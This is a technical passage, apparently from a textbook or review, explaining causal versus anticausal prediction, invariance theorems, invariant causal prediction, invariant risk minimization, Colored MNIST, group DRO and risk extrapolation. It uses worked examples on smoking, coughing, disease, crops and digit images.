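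If feature contamination is common, removing every spurious correlation from the training data would not be enough to make a network reliable in new domains. In the theoretical model, the network would generalize if training changed its weights only in the directions of the core features. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to find those directions without knowing the core features in advance.

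## Why predicting effects from causes should transfer better

In the clinics, the rule based on smoking stayed the same because smoking causes lung damage, while coughing results from it. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that the direction of causation matters for prediction in general. A task is causal if the input causes the label, as when a farmer predicts a harvest from rainfall. It is anticausal if the label causes the input, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms. Schölkopf and colleagues expect causal prediction to be easier because a real mechanism turns the input into the label, and the predictor only has to imitate it.

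### The cause and the mechanism

Take a cause $C$ and an effect $E$ with no hidden confounder. Their joint distribution is a product of two factors:

$$P(C,E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C)$$

The joint distribution of a cause $C$ and its effect $E$ can be written as $P(C)\,P(E \mid C)$. Here $P(C)$ is how often each value of the cause occurs, and $P(E \mid C)$ describes the mechanism that turns a value of the cause into an effect, usually with some noise. The same distribution can also be written as $P(E)\,P(C \mid E)$, but those two factors don't correspond to separate processes in the world. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) extends the first factorization to any number of variables, with one factor for each variable given its causal parents.

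The argument then assumes the independence of mechanism and input, which means that $P(E \mid C)$ and $P(C)$ contain no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. The cause and effect themselves are still correlated. The assumption is plausible for natural processes. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. Gene sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing process has probably changed little in evolution, so a model that learns it from one species may also work in another.

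In a causal task, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the mechanism. If the inputs in a new domain have a different distribution, there is no reason to expect the probability of the label given the input to change, so the result is covariate shift. In an anticausal task, the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, and the predictor has to learn

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

This depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of the label, so a change in either will normally change it.

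A causal mechanism can change even when we have no reason to expect it to. Fertilizer, for example, can alter how rainfall affects a harvest, and then the causal predictor fails too. The assumption that the mechanism is independent of its inputs is also less natural when people are part of the mechanism. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) consider one person who writes a question and another who answers it. If they are strangers, the questions carry no information about how the second person answers. But a teacher who knows the class may adjust the questions to the students, in which case the questions do carry information about how the students answer.

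Jin and colleagues also tested for this independence in translated text, where the original is the cause and the translation is the effect. If the mechanism and the input share no information, the shortest description of the data should give the cause first and then the effect given the cause. They collected six sets of sentence pairs whose original language they knew, and used language and translation models to measure how many bits it took to encode each set in either order. English originals with Spanish translations took 2,080 kilobits in the causal order and 2,427 in the reverse order.

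The causal order was shorter in five of the six sets. Some languages are easier for a model to compress, but that can't explain the whole pattern, because between English and Spanish, and between Spanish and French, the shorter order switched when the original language did. But between English and French, starting with the English was shorter even when the English was the translation (703 kilobits against 759). Jin and colleagues know of no established way to test such differences for statistical significance, so these results are mild support at best.

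### A disease and its symptom

Suppose a disease produces a symptom in 90% of the sick, and 10% of healthy people have the symptom for other reasons. The table compares an ordinary year with an outbreak, which changes only how common the disease is, and with a new strain, which changes only how the disease produces the symptom.

| | Ordinary year | Outbreak | New strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have the disease | 10% | 50% | 10% |
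| Sick people who have the symptom | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Healthy people who have the symptom | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| People who have the symptom | 18% | 50% | 15% |
| Chance of disease, given the symptom | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of disease, given no symptom | 1.2% | 10% | 4.7% |

The disease causes the symptom equally often in the ordinary year and in the outbreak, so the same rule for predicting the symptom from the disease works in both. A model trained in the ordinary year to predict the disease from the symptom would be wrong in the outbreak, giving a patient with the symptom a 50% chance of being sick when the true figure is 90%. The new strain changes how often the disease causes the symptom, which makes both predictors wrong.

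The outbreak does less damage than it seems to. As in the earlier pneumonia example, Bayes' rule can correct the error, and Schölkopf and colleagues give this as the solution when only the frequency of the label has changed. In terms of odds, where $P'$ is the new distribution:

$$\frac{P'(Y=1 \mid x)}{P'(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P'(Y=1)/P'(Y=0)}{P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)}$$

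The odds of having the disease in the population rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. The odds for a patient with the symptom therefore also rise ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 90%.

The correction requires the new frequency of the disease, which can sometimes be estimated from undiagnosed patients. If 34% of people now have the symptom and a fraction $p$ have the disease, then $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.34$, so $p$ is 30% and a patient with the symptom is sick with probability 79%. But this assumes that the mechanism is unchanged. The figure of 34% could also come from a bad pollen season that gives the symptom to about 28% of healthy people, with the disease still at 10%. A patient with the symptom would then be sick with probability 26%. Data on a single yes-or-no symptom can't show which factor has changed. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch ways to find out, but these need numerical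 data and assumptions about the noise.

The same asymmetry appears when the label is a number. Suppose a depot handles parcels of 0 to 10 kg, with all weights equally common, and its scale is off by up to 2 kg in either direction, with all errors equally likely. A reading of 11 kg must come from a parcel between 9 and 10 kg, so the best estimate is 9.5 kg. If the depot starts accepting parcels of up to 20 kg, with all weights still equally common, the same reading can come from anything between 9 and 13 kg, and the best estimate becomes 11 kg. The change doesn't affect predictions of the reading from the weight, since the average reading for a 9.5 kg parcel is still 9.5 kg.

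### What a stable mechanism does not guarantee

A predictor in a causal task may still need to adapt to new inputs because, as Schölkopf and colleagues note, limited data can favour a function that is too simple. For example, suppose the effect is the square of the cause and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through the data is $y = x - \frac{1}{6}$, which is never off by more than $\frac{1}{6}$ in that range. For an input of 3, it predicts about 2.8 instead of 9. The mechanism has not changed, but the line approximates it well only near the training range.

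More data from the same range would reveal the curve between 0 and 1, but not at 3. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that generalizing beyond the range of the training inputs requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. Their method assumes that the function continues as a straight line, which would be wrong here.

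### The worst-case theorem

The argument so far has considered one input at a time. Most real tasks have several kinds of input: some are causes of the label, some are effects, and some are only correlated with it. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove which of these inputs to use to limit the highest error in any domain.

Let $S$ be a set of features for which the distribution of the label given $X_S$ is the same in every domain, and let $N$ be the remaining features. The proposed predictor uses only $S$:

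$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain all distributions that share this conditional distribution of the label, however much they differ otherwise. (The theorem also has some technical conditions, such as continuous predictors.) Then for any other predictor $f$,

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f_S(X))^2\big] \;\le\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

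To prove this, take any domain $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}$ and shuffle the features in $N$ among its examples to make a second domain. This leaves the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ unchanged but makes $X_N$ independent of both. For any fixed value of $X_N$, the rival $f$ is a function of $X_S$ alone, and no such function has a lower squared error than the conditional expectation $f_S$. The error of $f$ in the shuffled domain is therefore at least as high as the error of $f_S$ in $Q$.

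In the smoking example, shuffling gives each patient another patient's cough value. This raises the squared error of the rule that uses both smoking and cough from 0.91 to 35.6, while the error of the rule that uses only smoking stays at 10.

The causal parents of the label are a set with the property the theorem requires, as long as nobody intervenes on the label itself, though the theorem is not stated in terms of causes. In a linear model, the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case risk, so *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) suggests that one could look for causes by minimizing that risk instead of searching for a causal graph.

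Each assumption has a definite place in the proof:

- **All parents are observed.** This is what makes the distribution of the label given $X_S$ the same everywhere. If a parent is missing from the data and its distribution changes, the average label for given values of the other parents can change too.
- **The label's own mechanism is untouched.** The proof compares $f$ with the best function of $X_S$ in the new domain. If the mechanism has changed, the $f_S$ from the training data is no longer that function.
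- **The shifts can be strong.** The shuffled domain has to be among those that might occur. If no real domain comes close to it, the rival never has to face its worst case.

The condition on the label can be relaxed slightly. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the label's noise to vary within bounds, since this leaves the best prediction unchanged. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) considers shifts in the label for linear models. If these shifts can be arbitrarily large, every linear predictor, including the causal one, has infinite worst-case error. The causal predictor remains protected against arbitrary changes in the features as long as the label shifts are bounded.

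Christiansen and colleagues show that even when a hidden variable influences both the features and the label, the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if at least one of the possible interventions removes that variable's influence on the features.

### When shifts are limited

The condition on strong shifts matters most in practice, because real domains rarely differ in every conceivable way. Suppose a farmer estimates the plant mass in a field from rainfall, which is a cause, and from the greenness of a satellite image, which is an effect. The rainfall estimate has an error variance of 10. The satellite estimate has an independent error whose variance depends on the haze and can be anything up to $V$. If the farmer gives the satellite a weight of $a$ and rainfall a weight of $1-a$, the highest possible squared error is

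$$10(1-a)^2 + Va^2$$

The best weight on the satellite estimate is $a = 10/(10+V)$, which gives a worst-case error of $10V/(10+V)$. With $V = 10$, the farmer should weight the two estimates equally, and the worst-case error is 5. With $V = 90$, the satellite estimate gets a weight of 0.1, and the worst-case error is 9. The weight falls to zero only as $V$ grows without limit, which leaves the causal rule with its error of 10.

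The causal rule is therefore the one to use when we assume no limit on the shift. Assuming a limit lowers the error if the limit holds, but can raise it otherwise. A farmer who prepares for $V = 10$ and then faces a variance of 90 has an error of 25, two and a half times that of the causal rule. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over some set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function on any subset, but may do worse on interventions outside the set.

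A feature that is not a cause can also be stable. If every satellite image comes from the same sensor under the same clear sky, the distribution of plant mass given rainfall and greenness is the same everywhere, and the theorem applies to both features together. However, including a feature whose own mechanism is stable can still raise the worst-case risk. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives an example and proposes estimating that risk for each subset of the stable features.

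In some settings, relying on the invariant features also gives the lowest average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a linear model with an extra feature $Z = \gamma Y + \text{noise}$, where $\gamma$ varies randomly between domains. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, a regression on the pooled data that includes $Z$ has a higher expected error in new domains than one that leaves it out. If $\gamma$ has a nonzero mean, leaving out $Z$ still gives a lower expected error when $\gamma$ varies enough between domains.

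They also tested the idea on yeast, using measurements of 6,170 genes' activity. The data included 160 samples without an intervention and 1,479 samples each with one known gene deleted. The task was to predict one gene's activity from the activity of others in a sample where one of those others had been deleted. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and regression on the pooled data still worked well. In 269 problems it was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and the same regression made much larger errors. The theory predicts this asymmetry under the kind of intervention it assumes, which gene deletion matches. However, deleting a gene is about as strong as an intervention can be, and the researchers chose the strongly correlated cases to make the task hard.

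Ordinary differences between populations may be much milder. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports simulations in which causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only after a strong shift. On 16 real tabular tasks, predictors that used all the features did better than those that used only causal ones. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these.

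### Do robust agents need a causal model?

The worst-case theorem derives robustness from knowledge of the causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result in the other direction in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent that makes a decision in each domain after learning how the domain has shifted. Its regret is how much worse it does than the best possible policy for that domain. If the regret is low across a large enough set of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to its goal, and if the regret is zero, the model is exact.

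The proof gives a procedure for recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor must decide, without examining patients, whether to treat them. Treating a sick patient is worth 1, treating a healthy one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the best policy is to treat whenever more than half of the patients are sick. Suppose also that 80% of heavy smokers get the disease.

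Now suppose that in a series of domains everyone smokes heavily and a vaccine protects a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of people. The share of sick people is $0.8(1-q)$, so a perfect doctor stops treating when $q$ passes 37.5%. An observer who sees only this switch can calculate that the share without the vaccine is $0.5/(1-0.375)$, or 80%. Repeating this with a different amount of smoking shows how much smoking affects the disease. (If the disease is too rare for the doctor to treat anyone, the observer can use domains in which some people are deliberately infected.) Making everyone cough would not change the switching point, which shows that coughing is not a cause. A doctor who makes small mistakes switches at slightly the wrong point, so the observer recovers an approximate model.

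The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not influence the variables it is reasoning about, and that the best decision differs between domains, since otherwise an agent could succeed without knowing anything about them. It also requires the agent to do well across a very large set of shifts, including interventions on each relevant variable and random mixtures of those interventions. A network that does well on a handful of new hospitals falls far short of this, so the theorem does not imply that it has learned a causal model.

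This is also not an exact converse of the worst-case theorem, because low regret differs from low worst-case risk. The farmer who uses only rainfall has an error of 10 in every domain, even on clear days when the satellite would allow an error below 1. That rule has the lowest worst-case risk under unlimited haze, but high regret on most days. To use it, the farmer only needs to know how rainfall affects the plants, whereas an agent with low regret must also know how the plants affect the image.

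### Evidence from unlabelled data

The independence of mechanism and input also implies when semi-supervised learning should help, which is easier to test than worst-case error. In semi-supervised learning, the learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution. The unlabelled examples carry information only about $P(X)$. In a causal task, $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, so unlabelled examples should not help, but in an anticausal task they may. For example, if a disease shifts the results of several blood tests at once, the results of undiagnosed patients may form two clusters, and a few diagnoses are then enough to show which cluster corresponds to the disease.

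Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against three earlier studies. They ran no new experiments, but sorted the studies' datasets into causal ones, anticausal or confounded ones, and unclear ones:

- The first study compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight datasets, with 100 labelled examples each. The unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets and made no significant difference on the only causal one.
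- The second covered 26 datasets and used self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples itself and then learns from them. It reduced the error on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets, but not significantly on the three causal ones.
- The third was about predicting numbers. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets ($p = 0.0156$) but usually made little difference on the nine causal ones ($p = 0.65$).

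The results are consistent with one another, but there were very few causal datasets, and a non-significant result on nine datasets is weak evidence that an effect is absent. Schölkopf and colleagues also acknowledge that their sorting was subjective. They counted a dataset as causal if they believed the input mainly caused the label, even if there might be some confounding.

Jin and colleagues did this on a larger scale for language tasks. They classified each task by whether the input or the output came first when the data was collected. Summarization is causal, because the article came before the summary. Judging the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion came before the review. Question answering can be either. In one well-known dataset, annotators chose a passage with the answer and then wrote a question for it, while in another the questions were real search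 queries that people answered later.

| Published results | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain from unlabelled data, in points | 0.04 (55 results, SD 4.23) | 1.70 (50 results, SD 2.05) | 0.011 |
| Mean gain from domain adaptation, in points | 5.18 (22 results, SD 6.57) | 1.26 (11 results, SD 1.79) | 0.023 |

The average gain from unlabelled data in causal tasks is almost exactly zero, as predicted. But the standard deviation is over four points, so unlabelled data must have helped or hurt considerably in many individual cases. If the data contained no useful information, most results should be close to zero. Jin and colleagues also warn that selection bias and differences in research effort between tasks may have exaggerated the contrast.

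The figures for domain adaptation are harder to interpret. They measure how much a model improves on an unadapted one after learning from a small labelled set in the new domain. Jin and colleagues expected larger gains in causal tasks because the mechanism carries over. But if the mechanism is the same, an unadapted model should already work well, so one could equally expect smaller gains.

They also ran a controlled experiment with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the original, so without noise the task is equally hard in both directions. They added noise to whichever text was to be the effect, then trained translation models with and without unlabelled text. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, unlabelled text added 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal direction and 38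 points in the anticausal one. The training method may have contributed to this gap, because the models learned from unlabelled text by removing noise from it, which is most of what the anticausal task requires.

### When the anticausal direction is easier

If unlabelled data help only in anticausal tasks, those tasks should have an advantage once some inputs from the new domain are available. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) analyse this case in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, for a learner with $m$ labelled examples from the old domain and $n$ unlabelled ones from the new one. The table shows, up to constant factors, how the learner's excess loss over the best possible predictor in the new domain depends on $m$ and $n$. Here $k$ is the number of possible inputs and $k'$ is the number of classes.

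| Task | What is the same in both domains | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $k/m$ |
| Causal | Not $P(Y \mid X)$ | Does not go to zero |
| Anticausal | $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Y)$ | $(k'+1)/(m+n)$ |
| Anticausal | $P(X \mid Y)$ only | $1/n + k'/(m+n)$ |
| Anticausal | Neither | $(k'+1)/n$ |

The number of unlabelled examples does not appear in the causal rows. If the mechanism of a causal task changes, a learner without new labels can't recover, however many new inputs it has. In an anticausal task, it can recover from a change in the mechanism, the label frequencies or both.

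This requires the unlabelled inputs to reveal the distribution of each class, which is a demanding condition. It can be met if each class follows a bell curve, for example, though the learner must still work out which curve belongs to which class. A single yes-or-no symptom doesn't provide enough information, which is why the 34% above had two explanations. Causal prediction should therefore transfer better when the new domain is unknown, as in strict out-of-distribution generalization. When a developer can first collect unlabelled data from the new domain, anticausal prediction may be easier to repair.

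### Are image labels causes or effects?

Applying this theory to image classification requires deciding whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, and the researchers who developed the theory disagree. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as their standard anticausal example, because they take the label to cause the image. When a person writes a 7, the label is their intention to write a 7, which causes the hand movement that produces the image.

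In the dialogue that closes the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, a fictional student called Eric objects that most supervised learning is causal. People label the images in a dataset by looking at them, and the network is trained to imitate those labels. Several annotators often label the same image to make the result nearly deterministic. If annotators follow the same practice in every domain, the probability of a label given the pixels is also the same in each.

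Both descriptions can be true of the same picture, because an intention can cause an image that then causes an annotation. The task is anticausal if the dataset's labels record the intention, and causal if they record the annotation. Arjovsky and colleagues mention X-rays whose labels come from a biopsy of the patient's tumour. That task is anticausal, since the tumour affects the X-ray. If a radiologist had labelled the same X-rays by eye, the task would be causal. Even then, the labelling mechanism might not be fully independent of the input, since a radiologist who knows that pneumonia is common this month may be more likely to see it in a faint shadow.

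If labels cause images (the anticausal reading), a model's probabilities go wrong when class frequencies change, Bayes' rule can correct them, and unlabelled images should help. If images cause labels (the causal reading), class frequencies don't matter and unlabelled images should be useless. Eric's friend Irma concludes that the causal reading would explain why ERM works so well in supervised learning. They agree that ERM could still fail for lack of data or capacity, or when the domains contain different kinds of images.

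For clear images, the dispute about label frequencies makes little practical difference. Suppose every digit is a 1 or a 7, and someone writing a 7 is 10,000 times as likely to produce a particular image as someone writing a 1. If sevens make up 10% of the digits, the image is a 7 with probability 99.91%. If they make up half, the probability is 99.99%. The frequencies matter only for ambiguous images, such as a 7 with a very short top stroke or a lung scan with a faint shadow.

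The cow on the beach is a problem on either reading. Annotators in any country would call it a cow, so on the causal reading the mechanism is intact and the network has failed in the same way as the straight line fitted to a curve, by learning a rule that works for the training pictures and is wrong elsewhere. Eric suggests that ERM could overcome this with data from a great many domains, if some available rule makes no errors in any domain.

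The worst-case theorem does not help much with the cow either. If the pixels cause the label, every pixel the annotator looks at may be a causal parent, including the grass, so the advice to use only the parents excludes nothing. If the animal causes the pixels, the label has no parents in the image, and the only predictor that is safe against arbitrary changes to the pixels gives every image the same answer. To justify relying on the shape and not the grass, we have to describe the image in terms of shapes and backgrounds. We also have to assume that the link between animal and shape is stable while the link between animal and background is not, which does not follow from the direction of causation between image and label.

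## Learning an invariant predictor from several domains

A learner cannot identify the stable features from one clinic's data, because smoking and coughing both predict lung damage there. Data from several clinics may make this possible, since some relations will differ between the clinics and others will not.

### Testing every subset of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a series of statistical tests. Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that the label is a linear function of its causal parents plus random noise, and that neither the function nor the distribution of the noise changes between domains. It has four steps:

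1. Choose a subset of the input variables and fit a linear regression of the label on them, using the pooled data.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and the predicted labels, and test whether they have the same mean and variance in every domain. If not, reject the subset.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one, which predicts the average label for everyone.
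4. Return the variables that appear in all the accepted subsets.

Suppose the variance of smoking is 10 in one clinic and 20 in another. In both clinics, the noise in lung damage has variance 10 and the noise in the cough has variance 1. With unlimited data, the tests give the following results.

| Inputs | Best rule, clinic 1 | Best rule, clinic 2 | Residual variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
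| None | Average | Average | 20 and 30 | Reject |
| Smoking | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 10 and 10 | Accept |
| Coughing | $0.952\,X_2$ | $0.968\,X_2$ | 0.95 and 0.97 | Reject |
| Both | $0.091\,X_1 + 0.909\,X_2$ | $0.091\,X_1 + 0.909\,X_2$ | 0.91 and 0.91 | Accept |

The method returns smoking because smoking is in both accepted subsets and coughing is in only one. This is correct even though the regression on both inputs is also invariant across these two clinics.

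Peters and colleagues illustrate the tests with yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in samples with a deleted gene than in normal samples, which rules out the empty subset. After they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the remaining difference was not significant, so the method accepts the subset containing only YPL273W.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most $\alpha$, the returned set $\hat{S}$ satisfies

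$$\Pr(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $S^*$ is the set of causal parents. The proof is short. The method tests $S^*$ itself only once, and accepts it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If it does, every variable that appears in all the accepted subsets must belong to $S^*$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the chance of naming even one false cause is therefore at most 5%, even if the method runs thousands of tests.

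The method is cautious because it returns a variable only if every accepted subset contains it. With a few hundred patients per clinic, the tests would probably miss the difference between slopes of 0.952 and 0.968. The method would then also accept coughing alone, which shares no variable with smoking alone, so it would return nothing. It also returns nothing if the clinics differ only in how lung damage causes coughing, because lung damage then has the same distribution in both and the empty subset passes. With a single domain, it never returns a variable except through a testing error. An empty result therefore doesn't mean that none of the inputs cause the label.

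A wrong model can have the same effect. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* explains that tests based on a linear model typically reject every subset if the true relation is strongly nonlinear. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) describes a version that can use decision trees instead of linear regression. But even a correct regression fails the test when the noise in the label changes between domains. For the earlier pair of clinics, where the noise variance was 10 in one and 20 in the other, the method would reject smoking.

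Researchers can also create domains by splitting one dataset, as long as the label does not influence the variable they split on. For example, they can split patients by age, but splitting them by how much they cough could destroy the invariance the method is meant to find.

None of this works on photographs. Even a small MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and so about $10^{236}$ subsets of pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest discarding most variables beforehand or limiting the size of the subsets. The deeper problem is that the same pixel may show a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in another, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the cow's shape.

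*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about any data in which each measured variable mixes causes and effects. Suppose a clinic records only two numbers for each patient, smoking plus coughing and smoking minus coughing. No subset of these numbers isolates smoking, but half their sum equals smoking. The learner therefore has to search over combinations of the inputs, which means learning a representation.

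### The two-level objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, searches for a representation $\Phi$ and a final step $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training domain } e$$

The sum is the training error, and minimizing it alone would be ERM. The constraint requires the predictor to be invariant, meaning that, given the representation, no other final step has a lower risk in any training domain. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose training text repeats "The capital of France is Berlin". Frequency alone would favour this false statement, but the statement would not hold up across independent sources.

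The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a single $\Phi$ requires solving a separate training problem in every domain. This is impractical because a network goes through a huge number of representations during training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, $\lambda \cdot D(w, \Phi, e)$, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best final step in domain $e$.

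The squared distance between $w$ and the best final step in the domain fails as a choice of $D$ even in the smoking example, although it is the obvious choice. Let the representation contain smoking and $c$ times the cough, and let $w = (1, 0)$, so the prediction uses only smoking. In the clinic where both smoking and the noise in lung damage have variance $s$, the best final step is $\left(\frac{1}{s+1}, \frac{s}{(s+1)c}\right)$. The table compares the distance penalty for $s = 10$ with the alternative Arjovsky and colleagues chose.

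| Factor $c$ on the cough | Squared distance | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the representation contains less of the cough, the best final step needs a larger weight to recover it. The distance therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, then drops to zero when the cough disappears. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the distance, so it would move away from the solution.

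The gradient penalty avoids this. At the best final step, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero, so the size of the gradient shows how far $w$ is from optimal. For the squared loss, and leaving out a constant factor, the penalty is

$$D(w, \Phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \big\|^2$$

In the example this equals $s^2c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as the cough disappears.

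One loophole remains. Dividing all the features by 100 and multiplying $w$ by 100 leaves every prediction the same but makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. To close it, Arjovsky and colleagues fix $w$ in advance and train only $\Phi$. They prove that for linear predictors a single fixed number is enough, so $\Phi$ can output the prediction itself and $w$ can be 1. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

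$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is zero in a domain if multiplying all predictions there by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

The two original training clinics, with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, show how this can work. For the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$, half the derivative in the penalty is

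$$s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2$$

This can be zero for two different values of $s$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. So the only rules with no penalty are predicting from smoking alone and predicting the average for everyone. Of these two, the first term favours the smoking rule. But the smoking rule has a total squared error of 30, compared with 1.9 for the ERM rule, so $\lambda$ has to be large. If it is below about 41, the ERM rule has the lower sum of error and penalty. The penalty also makes the problem non-convex, so training can end at different solutions depending on where it starts.

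### How many domains the linear guarantee needs

An invariant predictor for the training domains is useful only if it is also invariant in new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models under certain conditions. The label must be a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus independent noise, and the inputs a linear mixture of those variables and others whose relation to the label may change. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent features it keeps. Then a predictor that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains if there are more than

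$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training domains and they differ enough from one another. (Random splits of one dataset would not count.) With ten inputs, this means more than seven domains if the representation keeps five features, and more than 19 if it keeps only one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The smoking example has two inputs and one stable feature, so the formula requires more than three domains, although two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that two or three domains were often enough in their experiments. In simulations with ten causes, ten effects and three training domains, IRMv1 estimated the causal weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction, which rejected most of the true causes.

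The theorem does not guarantee that IRMv1 will find a representation of the right rank. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

### Colored MNIST

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests a nonlinear model mainly on Colored MNIST, a dataset where colour predicts the label better than the digit does in training. Each image first gets a label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The label is then flipped with probability 25%, so even a model that recognises every digit can predict the label only 75% of the time. Finally, the image is coloured red or green according to the resulting label, but it gets the wrong colour in 20% of images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

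| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

A model that predicts from colour alone would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test domain. The ERM network's accuracies are close to these, but its training accuracy is above 85%, so it has probably also memorized some of the flipped labels.

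IRMv1 closed most of the gap between ERM and the network given no colour information. The network trained with IRMv1 was not fully invariant, particularly where its outputs were extreme. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images with extreme outputs to reveal the small differences between the training domains.

The result shows that the penalty can make a neural network ignore a stronger signal in favour of a more stable one, but the task suits the method unusually well. It has one spurious feature, whose strength clearly differs between the training domains, and nothing else changes. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the features for each label across domains could in principle solve this task equally well.

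### Controlling the risks directly

Other objectives work with the risks in the training domains and do not ask whether the final step is optimal. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the highest risk in any group, where a group can be a domain or a smaller category such as cows on sand. Risk extrapolation, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), tries to make the risks equal. Its simpler version adds their variance to the training error, with a weight $\beta$:

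$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

Another version minimizes the largest weighted sum of the risks, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. With two domains and a lowest allowed weight of −1, the largest sum is twice the higher risk minus the lower one. If a rule's error is 10% in one domain and 20% in another, this sum is 30%, which allows for a third domain where the error is that high.

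Colored MNIST shows why the negative weight matters. The table compares a rule that predicts from the colour with one that predicts from the digit, using error rates as the risks.

| Quantity to minimize | Colour rule | Digit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (ERM) | 15% | 25% |
| Highest error in a training domain (group DRO) | 20% | 25% |
| Extrapolated error (REx) | 30% | 25% |

Only REx selects the digit. Group DRO would also select it if the groups were the four combinations of label and colour, since the colour rule is always wrong in two of them. But defining those groups requires knowing in advance that colour is the misleading feature.

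Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO also fails in large networks when used alone. These networks can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups, which leaves no worst group to improve. Combining group DRO with strong regularization (a heavy penalty on large weights, or stopping the training early) raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

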